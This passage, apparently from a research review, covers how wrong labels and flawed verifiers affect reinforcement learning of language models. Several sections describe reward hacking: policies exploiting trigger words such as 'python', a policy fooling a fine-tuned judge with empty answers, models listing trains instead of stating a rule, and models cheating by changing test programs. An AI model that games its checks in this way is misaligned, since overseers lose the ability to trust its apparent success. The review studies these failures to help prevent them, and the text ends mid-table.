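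Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong labels for three passes. Its accuracy was lower than that of a model trained on clean labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. Rewarding any response with a boxed answer led to accuracy 1.2 to 5.6 points higher than training on the wrong labels. This reversed the order in Shao and colleagues' experiment, where wrong labels beat that format reward by about 10 points.

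The score may still rise above the untrained model's, as both experiments found. Zhu and Kang also found that single attempts were slightly better after training on wrong labels. The format reward does at least as well without any labels, which suggests that the improvement came from learning the format.

Zhu and Kang attribute Shao and colleagues' optimistic result mainly to correct labels hidden in the data, but their own results suggest that this is only part of the reason. Mixing wrong labels into clean data lowered the score by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 when all were. If the loss grows at a roughly constant rate in between, making 16.4% of the labels correct would recover about 1.5 points. The gap between wrong and correct labels on MATH-500 was 5.0 points in the original experiment and 9.0 in Zhu and Kang's, so about 2.5 points of the difference remain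 unexplained. The learning rate is one possible explanation. Chen and colleagues, who followed the original settings, list a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and Zhu and Kang used a rate ten times as high.

Zhu and Kang conclude that no share of wrong labels is safe. The trend supports this, though the 1.5-point loss with 10% wrong labels could be due to chance on benchmarks of this size.

### How the model's own mistakes get reinforced

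In the plane puzzle, suppose five of the eight rollouts give 1/100, two give 1/2 and one gives something else. If the label is the model's most common answer, it will be 1/100. The five rollouts that match it get an advantage of +0.77 each, and the other three, including both correct ones, get −1.29. After a few updates, perhaps seven of the eight rollouts give 1/100. Once all eight do, every advantage is zero and the policy stops learning from the puzzle. Correcting the key at that point might not help, because the policy would rarely produce the correct answer.

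A wrong label of this kind is unusually easy to learn. The policy already tends to give that answer, so nearly every group contains a response to reinforce. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. Consistent with this, the average reward in their training records was 149% higher with wrong labels than with clean ones. The run with wrong labels would have seemed to be going much better if judged by reward alone.

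The policy's entropy, which measures how varied its outputs are, was 9% lower on average. This matters for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The policy trained on wrong labels beat the untrained model only at k = 1, and was up to 6.1 points worse with more attempts. So it became a little more reliable on problems it could already solve, but could solve fewer problems overall. Training on clean labels improved pass@k at every k tested.

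Responses also got shorter, by 5.2% to 23.9% depending on the share of wrong labels. On AIME, the average length fell from 1,343 tokens with clean labels to 932 when all labels were wrong. Zhu and Kang take this as a sign of weaker reasoning. Shorter responses aren't necessarily worse, but their reading seems plausible given the drop in pass@k.

Labels unrelated to the problem did even more harm. When Zhu and Kang gave each problem a random answer, such as a whole number between 1 and 1,000, the policy finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. Unlike Shao and colleagues' random reward, which accepts half of all responses regardless of content, random labels reject nearly all of them. If one rollout in a group of 16 matches by luck, it gets an advantage of nearly +4, so the strongest updates in the run may well come from lucky guesses.

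### Do better algorithms help?

Zhu and Kang point out that the random flips in Lv and colleagues' runs don't resemble the errors of a rule-based checker, so an algorithm that tolerates such flips may still fail when the answer key is wrong.

They tried five alternatives to standard GRPO on data with half the labels wrong. The first two were Dr. GRPO and DAPO. DAPO discards groups with identical rewards and also loosens the upper clipping limit. The third, SAPO, adapts the clipping during training. The fourth, truncated importance sampling (TIS), corrects for small differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them. The fifth was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, for which they supplied the true error rates.

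None of these methods beat standard GRPO by more than 2 points on all the benchmarks, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below standard GRPO with clean labels. Their pass@k was no better either. This is roughly to be expected, since none of them can identify which labels are wrong.

### Errors made by people

Wrong labels from a model are a harsh test because they match the policy's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang therefore also used errors that people had made in BIRD, a dataset of ordinary English questions, each paired with an SQL database query meant to answer it. The policy writes a query, and the verifier accepts it if it returns the same result as the reference query.

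Zhu and Kang randomly selected 600 training examples. One author corrected each example and another checked the correction. They found errors in 372 examples (62%). They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original examples and, separately, on the corrected ones. They tested the models on different questions that other people had already corrected. Models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower in accuracy than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

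Both conditions had the same number of examples, so the labels must account for the gap. (One data file's name suggests the corrected set may have had 588 examples, which would have put it at only a slight disadvantage.) The forward correction, configured for a 62% label error rate, didn't consistently help and left the models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind.

This is some of the best evidence that label quality matters, since the errors are natural, the models are large and come from several families, and the benchmark has been cleaned. The 62% may overstate how many rewards were wrong, because a faulty query sometimes returns the right result by chance. Zhu and Kang didn't train on a larger uncorrected sample, so the experiment doesn't show how many uncorrected examples would train a model as well as 600 corrected ones.

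### Wrong labels that the policy never produces

A wrong label can mislead the policy only if some rollout matches it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label "active" if the policy has some chance of producing it and "inactive" if it has none. If the key for the plane puzzle read "banana", all eight rollouts would get a reward of zero, so their advantages would also be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the puzzle. An inactive label wastes computing time and shrinks the useful dataset, while an active one can also reinforce a wrong answer.

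If the answer key contains a wrong answer that the policy gives 1% of the time, that answer appears in about 8% of groups of eight rollouts and 47% of groups of 64. Sampling more rollouts per prompt therefore makes rare correct answers easier to find, but also makes the policy more likely to be rewarded for matching a wrong label.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of each kind. For inactive labels, they used strings that the model was unlikely to write. For active ones, they used wrong answers that the policy gave during training, so the label stayed within reach as the policy changed. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, where the untrained model scored 24.8. The columns headed OLR are for a method they propose for repairing labels:

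| Wrong labels | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, with OLR | Active, GRPO | Active, with OLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

With 90% inactive labels, the policy had only 80 usable problems, but it did about as well as with 400. With 90% active labels, it ended up worse than before training. At lower percentages, the two kinds of wrong label differ less than one might expect on mathematics. The difference is larger on three tests of science and general knowledge, where the policy averaged 57.2 when half the labels were inactive and 49.1 when half were active.

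Yang and colleagues also ran the 50% condition with 4,000 problems, which allows a rough comparison between more data and better labels. Using five times as many problems raised the mathematics average from 35.5 to 37.8 with active labels and from 36.1 to 40.5 with inactive ones. Keeping 800 problems but reducing the share of wrong labels from 50% to 10% raised the averages to 38.2 and 44.5. Better labels therefore helped more than extra problems in both cases, though by only 0.4 points with active labels. These results come from one small model, so they are weak grounds for a general estimate of how much extra data would make up for wrong labels.

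### Repairing labels during training

With half the labels wrong, Yang and colleagues noticed that the policy at first improved about as fast on the mislabelled problems as on the others, as measured by whether its most common answer was correct. It fell behind only later. They explain this by the parameters that all the problems share, since learning to solve correctly labelled problems also helps with the mislabelled ones. In their model, correct answers gain on wrong labels as long as the share of wrong labels, ρ, stays below

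$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma\,G_c}{\gamma\,G_c + G_n}$$

Here $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, and γ measures how much progress on one problem carries over to another. If $G_c$ and $G_n$ are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third.

Their method, Online Label Refinement (OLR), uses this early period to find better labels. For the first few passes through the data (five worked best), the policy trains on the original labels while the program records the policy's most common answer to each problem. After that, the program replaces a label with the policy's current most common answer if the share of rollouts giving the most common answer has been rising from pass to pass and the current answer has been the most common in more passes than any other. Otherwise the original label stays.

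OLR raised the mathematics average at every noise level, by 3.6 points on average for inactive labels and 3.9 for active ones. With half the labels active and wrong, over 90% of the answers it selected were correct, and dropping either condition made the selection about 20 points less accurate. OLR also did better than TTRL, which uses no labels and rewards agreement with the policy's own majority answer. TTRL averaged 36.9, slightly more than ordinary GRPO did with half the labels wrong, while OLR reached 41.9 with active labels and 44.9 with inactive ones. On 4,000 problems, OLR added 3.6 and 5.6 points.

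All the main results come from Qwen3-4B-Base, and the benchmarks include MATH-500, which Wu and colleagues believe the Qwen3 models have partly memorized too. The gains are also uneven. With 90% active labels, OLR raised the policy's score only to 25.1, barely above where it started.

A more basic problem is that Yang and colleagues' theory assumes the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong label. That assumption would usually fail in Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiment, where the labels were the model's own preferred wrong answers. In the plane puzzle, training on the label 1/100 makes that answer increasingly common and keeps it in first place. OLR uses these two signs to identify a correct answer, so it would leave the wrong label unchanged.

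## What happens when the model can find wrong answers that the verifier accepts?

A flaw in the verifier can let the same trick earn reward on every problem in the training set, whereas a wrong reference answer affects only one problem. Each reward makes the policy more likely to use the trick again.

Take the verifier that searches the whole text for "1/2", or whatever the key is. Suppose the policy can't solve any of its problems, but 1% of its responses list many candidate answers, including the right one. About 8% of groups of eight contain such a response, and it usually gets an advantage of +2.65 because the verifier rejects the other seven. The update makes these lists more common. By the time they make up 10% of responses, 57% of groups contain at least one. Each list now gets a smaller advantage, but there are more of them. If h is the share of responses that use the trick, their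 combined weight in an update with large groups is

$$h\,\sqrt{\frac{1-h}{h}} = \sqrt{h(1-h)}$$

This is 0.10 when h is 1%, 0.30 at 10% and 0.50 at 50%. It falls again when h is above 50%. Once every response uses the trick, every advantage is zero, so learning stops and the model keeps using the trick. Moya and colleagues showed in theory that correctness can fall in this way while the reward rises. Whether it does in practice depends on the flaw and on the policy.

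### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested this on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with DAPO. Since a program can write and check any number of such sums, each of the 500 steps used 64 new problems with four rollouts each, and the policy saw 32,000 problems without a single repeat. Egashira and colleagues then added one kind of error at a time to the correct checker. These are the percentages of 500 new problems that each trained model solved in a single attempt:

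| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
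| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

Before training, the two models solved 20.6% and 16.2%.

In a delayed run, the policy learns more slowly but ends up close to the clean result. OLMo's 80.0 is only loosely close, though a longer run might have narrowed the gap. Systematic false negatives had this effect even when the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic.

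In a plateau, the policy improves and then stops too early. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every rollout then got full reward, so making answers exact earned almost no extra reward. The policy still hadn't lost much ability. With 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen model trained on "Certainly" solved 90.0%, compared with 91.0% after clean training. The gains in these runs may be smaller than they look, because sampling the untrained Qwen model with less randomness raised its single-attempt score from 20.6% to 53.3%.

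When training collapses, the policy loses abilities it had before training. The Qwen model trained with a verifier that accepts wrong answers containing the word "python" solved only 4.0% of problems within 16 attempts, down from 86.2% before training. A verifier that accepts a random half of all wrong answers has a far higher initial error rate, but it lowered this model's score by 3 points, compared with 85 for the "python" verifier.

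The same three outcomes appeared with two other training algorithms, with three random seeds, and in a shorter run of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Why one trigger does more damage than another

The verifier rewarded the single words "Certainly" and "python" equally, but as the policies learned to include them, the rest of the response changed too. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic, while those rewarded for "python" wrote code that they couldn't run and made up its output. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a similar habit, but its responses with code were more often correct, so the effect of the behaviour depends on the model and task.

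Egashira and colleagues measure this with the "conditional advantage" of a trigger t. Let $S_t$ be the set of responses that contain the trigger, and let $A^*(y_i)$ be the advantage that a perfect verifier would have given to response $y_i$. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

C is positive if responses with the trigger are correct more often than the other responses to the same problems, and negative if they are correct less often.

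To see how C relates to damage, they collected 10,240 responses from the untrained OLMo model and listed three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained about 60 separate policies, each with a verifier that accepted any response containing one particular phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Phrase that the verifier accepts | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final share correct |
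|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The first two phrases are a normal part of correct working. The policy used them more and more, and accuracy levelled off as the verifier began to accept everything. The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but the run with one went nearly as well as clean training, while in the run with the other the policy collapsed and ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

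Egashira and colleagues only name the two factors, initial frequency and conditional advantage. Gupta and Joshi summarize the finding as damage following the product of the two, but that doesn't fit these four runs, because "Let me verify" has the second-lowest product but did the least harm. A better reading is that, for a phrase that goes with wrong answers, the initial frequency determines whether the policy adopts it at all, and the conditional advantage determines whether adopting it leads to a plateau or a collapse.

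A rare phrase can die out even though it always earns full reward. As the policy learns to solve the sums, it produces fewer responses of the kind that tend to be wrong, and the phrase disappears with them. If the phrase is common from the start, the reward can increase its use faster than this process reduces it. This resembles the negative leakage in Moya and colleagues' theory. The starting frequency a phrase needs to survive is unclear. In these two examples it is between 6% and 13%, but they cover one model on one task, and the experiment didn't include phrases that start below 5%.

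The direction of the errors a verifier accepts also matters. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of acceptable approximate answers, so that the verifier accepted wrong answers on only one side of the true value. This verifier made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but the final policies were worse, especially for OLMo. This is probably because accepting errors on only one side trains the policy to give answers that are too high or too low, whereas its answers stay centered on the true value when errors on both sides are accepted.

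The same flaw can also affect policies differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, collapsed under most of the approximate-answer verifiers and plateaued only when the verifier's tolerance was as small as 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them taught it nothing useful.

### How often a trusted check is needed

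Training for longer doesn't repair a plateau or a collapse, so Egashira and colleagues tried switching to the perfect verifier at regular intervals. When they used it on one step in ten, the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. With "python", the policy still collapsed at that rate, though slightly more slowly, and they had to use the perfect verifier on every second step to prevent it. In a run of 500 steps with 256 rollouts each, the perfect verifier would have to give 12,800 verdicts at one step in ten, or 64,000 at every second step.

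In most of these runs the policy kept the trigger anyway and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty verifier then accepted every response, so its steps had no effect, their rollouts were wasted, and all further learning came from the trusted verifier's steps. Moya and colleagues got good results from auditing a random quarter of accepted responses, but they used the audits to train directly against the errors they found, which alternating the verifiers doesn't do.

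### A judge that looked better and trained worse

Egashira and colleagues chose their triggers by hand, so their work doesn't show whether policies exploit the flaws of real verifiers. Huang and colleagues found that policies sometimes do. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a two-stage verifier, in which a small language model reviewed the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. At each checkpoint, they had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems and compared this oracle reward with the training reward.

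Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of one of the reviewing models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on about 20,000 examples of correct verification. The copy was more accurate than the original on a fixed set of answers. During policy training, the copy's reward tracked the oracle reward for about 450 steps, then rose sharply while the oracle reward fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit almost empty or meaningless answers. The two rewards diverged in the same way after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1, another set of mathematics problems, and after about 200 steps on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers science and other subjects.

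These are the best scores from each run. The first two columns give averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Verifier in training | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and the original small model | 57.3 | | |
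| Rules and general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules and the fine-tuned copy | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

On science questions, training with the fine-tuned copy did not improve the policy. The table uses the best checkpoint of each run, so it doesn't show most of the collapse. A team without an oracle might well have kept the last checkpoint because its training reward was higher.

The policy didn't exploit the original small model, and Huang and colleagues suggest the policy wasn't strong enough to find that model's flaws. This is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because in their attack tests the original accepted meaningless text 20.8% of the time and the fine-tuned copy only 10.6%, yet the policy used meaningless text against the copy. The two judges also had different prompts, and only the copy's prompt included the problem. Chance may have played a part too. Gupta and Joshi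 cite an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which a policy trained against a judge on mathematics problems collapsed with five of ten random seeds, mostly into empty outputs.

General-verifier, another fine-tuned judge, also failed many of the attack tests, but the policy didn't exploit it either. So fine-tuning a judge doesn't always make it exploitable, and the policy won't always find a weakness that researchers can demonstrate. The clearest success was xVerify-3B-Ia, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. It resisted nearly all the attacks, and in training its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward.

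### A checker that tests the wrong thing

A verifier that applies its standard without error can still be exploited if the standard is wrong. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used puzzles in which a model sees several trains, some travelling east and some west, and has to find a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The obvious verifier applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether it gives the right directions. A response that only lists which trains go east passes this check, although it contains no rule.

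Helff and colleagues closed this loophole with a second checker that renames the trains and cars before applying the rule, so a real rule about red cars still works but a list of names doesn't. They then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B that differed only in the checker. With the first checker, the training reward and the reward that the stricter checker would have given rose together until about step 250. The training reward then kept climbing while the other levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. When the stricter checker provided the training reward, the gap stayed near zero. This is a single pair of runs, but since only the checker differed, it is good evidence that the checker caused the behaviour.

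Models already in use do the same thing on these puzzles. Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 of them to each of 16 models or settings. The models not trained by RLVR never answered with a list, while GPT-5-nano did so on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles. (The training methods of OpenAI's models are presumed.) Across all models, 40 of the list answers were to puzzles in the easier half and 458 to puzzles in the harder half. GPT-5-nano gave most of them, but GPT-5-mini also gave more on the harder puzzles. Giving GPT-5-mini more time to reason raised its count from 0 to 32 and then to 84, so some of the extra computing time went into finding the shortcut.

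### Weak tests that did little harm

The best evidence against expecting disaster comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, in which Chuyifei Zhang trained small models on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP dataset. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, while others used about 105 automatically generated tests per task, with the same models, tasks, seeds and number of steps. Zhang fixed the main analysis before seeing the results, including a limit of 1.5 points on the loss that would count as harmless.

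Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B's training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the larger set. On new tasks scored by the larger set, the model trained with the original tests did only 0.20 points worse, and the upper end of the estimate was 0.75. Two other small models gave similar results. The comparison even slightly favoured the runs with stricter tests, because they had trained with the same kind of tests that scored the new tasks.

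About 15% of the programs that the weak tests accepted failed the larger set of tests. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of these programs and judged 47.6% to be wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests. The 15% share hardly changed during training, and the untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. The weak tests therefore rewarded mistakes the models already made, and the policy didn't learn to make more of them.

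The probable reason is that these mistakes have nothing in common. Each one passes because of a gap in one task's tests, and the habit that produces it doesn't help with the next task. In the largest group of recurring errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. By contrast, adding "Certainly" works on every sum, and a list of names works on every train puzzle. Within a task, a wrong program that passes gets the same advantage as a correct one, so the reward favours the mistake only when the group contains no correct program. This was the case in 12% to 14% of the groups with an accepted program.

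The result is only partly reassuring, because all three models have just 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks are short. Training also achieved very little. The Qwen model gained less than 3 points on new tasks in either group, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of its gain. The loss could be larger in a run that teaches the policy more.

### What makes an error exploitable

A policy can learn to exploit a verifier's error only if it sometimes produces the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" in the arithmetic experiments, so a verifier that would have ruined the other two models had no effect on it. Earlier training can change which wrong answers a model produces. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by changing the test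 program. Two of six models then began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their performance only levelled off. Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all in either case.

Some properties that a verifier wrongly rewards are also hard for the policy to learn to produce. When Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that accepted any response within a certain range of lengths, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3 and the verifier only delayed training. The policy exploited ranges near 300 more successfully, but its responses would have ended up at about that length anyway.

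The error also has to earn reward reliably. Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiments with triggers that worked only some of the time. When "python" worked 80% of the time, neither policy collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policies ignored the trigger and did almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a lower conditional advantage, but that can't be right, because conditional advantage depends on the true reward and not on how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is that a correct answer is always rewarded, so the policy gains by being right unless the trigger always works too.

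By the same logic, training reinforces an accepted wrong answer more strongly when correct answers are rare. In a group of eight with no correct answers, one wrong answer that the verifier accepts gets an advantage of +2.65. If six of the others are correct, the same wrong answer gets only +0.38, a seventh as much. This is consistent with Helff and colleagues' results, where shortcuts were concentrated on hard puzzles. Gupta and Joshi also cite work by Wu and Tang, who let a policy modify the program that scored it. The policy's first attempts failed and it stopped making them, but it later tried again and succeeded, most readily when it could earn little reward by solving the tasks.

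Two verifier flaws can interact in ways that are hard to predict. Egashira and colleagues combined the verifier that rejected English with the one that accepted "Certainly", and gave no reward to responses that triggered both flaws. Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly", and was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed.

### Longer runs and more prompts

None of these experiments varied the number of distinct prompts while keeping the flaw the same, so what follows about data volume is inference. If the policy produces a trigger once in 100,000 responses, a run with 128,000 rollouts, like those on decimal sums, has about a 28% chance of never producing it. Huang and colleagues used 1,024 prompts per step with eight rollouts each, or about 3.7 million rollouts in the first 450 steps, in which the same trigger would appear about 37 times. More rollouts give the policy more chances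 to produce the trigger, though producing it once doesn't mean that the policy will adopt it.

Adding prompts to the dataset gives the policy more chances to exploit the verifier if the same trick works on them. Using new prompts doesn't prevent this by itself, since the arithmetic models collapsed without ever seeing a problem twice. Added prompts that the verifier checks properly should make exploitation less likely, because they give the policy more reward for correct answers.

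The evidence about training length is more direct. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge would have looked sound on DeepScaleR if training had stopped at step 400, and the train checker would have looked sound at step 200. Helff and colleagues also tested two 32-billion-parameter OLMo models. The first never used the shortcut, while its successor, which was trained longer with RLVR, used it on 13 of 1,000 puzzles. That comparison is weaker because nobody controlled for other differences between the models.

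By contrast, when Zhang doubled training to 800 steps for two of the three small models, the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones didn't grow. For the Llama model, though, the comparison could easily have missed a rise of about four percentage points. Both models also trained on the same 250 tasks as before, so they had more time to find gaps in the tests but no new gaps to find.

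## Does a stronger or better-matched verifier produce a better model?

When researchers compare verifiers on the same prompts and starting policy, the better verifier usually produces a better model, but the gain ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 points. The gain is small when simple rules already recognize most correct answers and large when they don't. A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of responses is a poor predictor of how well it will train a policy.

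### Judges of different sizes

Besides flipping test results at random, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with language models as judges in place of the tests. The judge read a program and predicted whether it would pass each test, without running anything. Plesner and colleagues used two judges from the Qwen3 family, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, and scored the trained policies by running the real tests:

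| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.487 | |
| 4B judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| 30B judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |

Measured by each run's best score, training with the 30B judge achieved 93% of the gain from training with real tests, and training with the 4B judge achieved about half. With the 4B judge, the model's score peaked early and then fell, while the reward from the judge kept rising.

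The 4B judge recognized more than 90% of the correct programs, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between about 0.72 and 0.85. Even so, the policy trained with it did worse than policies trained on real tests with 40% of the groups flipped, whose best scores averaged 0.817. The judge probably misreads code in recurring ways that the policy can learn from, whereas random flips of a whole group largely cancel out over many updates.

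The gap between the two judges may not be entirely due to their quality. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once and measured it on the outputs of the policy it was training. A policy that writes fewer correct programs lowers its judge's precision, so low precision can be a result of bad training as well as a cause. The rules for turning verdicts into rewards also changed during the project, and the surviving records don't show which version each judge run used.

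Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, separate the parts of a verifier more cleanly. They trained Command R7B, a small Cohere model, to follow instructions with several requirements, such as a fixed number of bullet points and a forbidden word. A language model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A judge answers each question about a response, and the simplest reward is the share of "yes" answers. Errors can come from the judge or the checklist, much as a mathematics verifier's errors can come from how it compares answers or from the answer key.

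All the requirements belonged to 25 types that a program can check exactly, so Dash and colleagues could vary the judge and the checklist separately and compare both with a perfect verifier. These are the policy's scores after 200 steps on IFEval, a benchmark with the same 25 types, where it started at 73.9:

| Judge | Checklists by the untrained policy | Checklists by DeepSeek-R1 | True requirements |
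|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | | 73.8 | |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.1 | 82.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.0 | 84.0 | 86.6 |

Training with the exact program as the verifier gave a score of 87.2. Training with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, given the true requirements as its checklist, came within 0.6 points of that, so a language model can be nearly as effective as a perfect verifier. Training with the untrained policy as the verifier produced no improvement.

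A larger judge helped more when the checklists were worse. Moving from GPT-OSS-20B to GPT-OSS-120B added 5.9 points with the worst checklists, 1.6 with DeepSeek-R1's and 0.7 with the true requirements. With the 20B judge, replacing DeepSeek-R1's checklists with the true requirements added 3.5 points, about twice as much as keeping those checklists and using the larger judge. Dash and colleagues report results at the best learning rate for each setting, so differences of a point or less could easily be chance.

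### Adding a model to a rule-based checker

For mathematics with short answers, the usual way to improve a rule-based verifier is to keep the rules and add a small model. Huang and colleagues tested a two-stage hybrid of this kind, in which the model can restore a correct answer that the rules rejected but can't overrule an acceptance. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the verifier recognized about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers, and its precision stayed above 98%. The policy trained with it scored 2.3 points higher in mathematics than the one trained with rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer.

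Using that extra time for more training steps would probably have helped less, because Huang and colleagues found that the gap between the two runs didn't shrink as training continued. *TinyV*, a similar hybrid, gained about 2.6 points and took roughly 6% more time per step.

One would expect a hybrid to help most where the rules fail most often. Huang and colleagues added the same judge, general-verifier, to Math-Verify on three training sets:

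| Training set | Correct answers that Math-Verify rejects | Policy's gain from adding general-verifier |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 6% | 2.0 points |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 12% | 1.9 points |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science and other subjects) | 53% | 3.6 points |

The gain was largest on WebInstruct-Verified, but it was not proportional to the errors. The rules rejected more than half of the correct answers there, yet training with them still raised the policy's score on graduate-level science questions by 5.0 points, compared with 8.6 for the hybrid. This fits the theory that false negatives mostly slow learning down. The rows are only roughly comparable because the mathematics policies were evaluated on different tests from the science policy.

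### Answers that are hard to check

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest differences between verifiers. It trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two datasets, using three verifiers for each. The answers in DeepScaleR are mostly numbers or short expressions. The Principia Collection has 248,748 synthetic problems in graduate-level mathematics and physics, with answers such as equations, matrices and piecewise functions. These answers can take many equivalent forms, and even small differences in form can cause Math-Verify to reject a correct answer. For example, it failed to match $-4in$ with $-4n\mathrm{i}$.

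The untrained model averaged 13.3 over a mixture of tests with formulas, numbers or multiple-choice options as answers. After training, the averages were:

| Verifier | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on the Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The best verifier beat the worst by 1.8 points when the training data was DeepScaleR and by 22.3 points when it was the Principia Collection. Switching from DeepScaleR to the harder Principia Collection raised the average score by about 1.4 points with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, but lowered it by 12.4 points with the rule-based Math-Verify. A team that had only Math-Verify would have concluded that the harder problems were bad training data.

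The strangest result is for general-verifier, which helped on all three of Huang and colleagues' datasets but here left the policy worse than before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 12.5% to 0.4%. Training for too long can't easily explain the drop, because Aggarwal and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint using a separate validation set. The hybrid's rules can't easily explain it either, since they don't prevent the judge from accepting a wrong answer.

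Aggarwal and colleagues tested the verifiers on 168 pairs of an answer and a key that people had labelled as equivalent or not. General-verifier agreed with the labels on 82.7% of the pairs and GPT-OSS-120B on 95.2%. They suggest from this that even a slightly imperfect verifier can ruin training. But general-verifier's precision and recall imply that it wrongly accepted about 14 of the 93 incorrect answers, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly accepted 2. A policy that rarely solves a problem would get much of its reward from these wrong acceptances and could learn to cause more of them. That may have happened in this run, but nobody recorded an oracle reward that could confirm it.

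The 168 pairs are also unusual because Aggarwal and colleagues chose only cases on which Math-Verify and another judge, OpenAI's o3, had disagreed. Exactly one of the two is right on each pair, so o3's score of 94% meant that Math-Verify had to score 6%. Neither figure estimates accuracy on ordinary answers.

The winning verifier may have had an advantage on the Principia Collection too. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the problems, and the answer keys are the majority answers from its eight attempts. A different judge of equal accuracy might have agreed with those keys less often. Any such advantage wouldn't have affected the final scores directly, because o3 graded the formulas.

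In a second experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, the policy's training problems and their keys all came from an existing mathematics dataset. They selected 3,000 problems whose answers Math-Verify can check and 3,000 whose answers it can't, and trained Qwen3-1.7B on each set. The alternative to Math-Verify was Qwen3-32B, which they had first trained to judge answers against a key. These are average scores on four mathematics contests, where the policy started at 38.2:

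| Verifier | Problems that rules can check | Problems that rules can't check |
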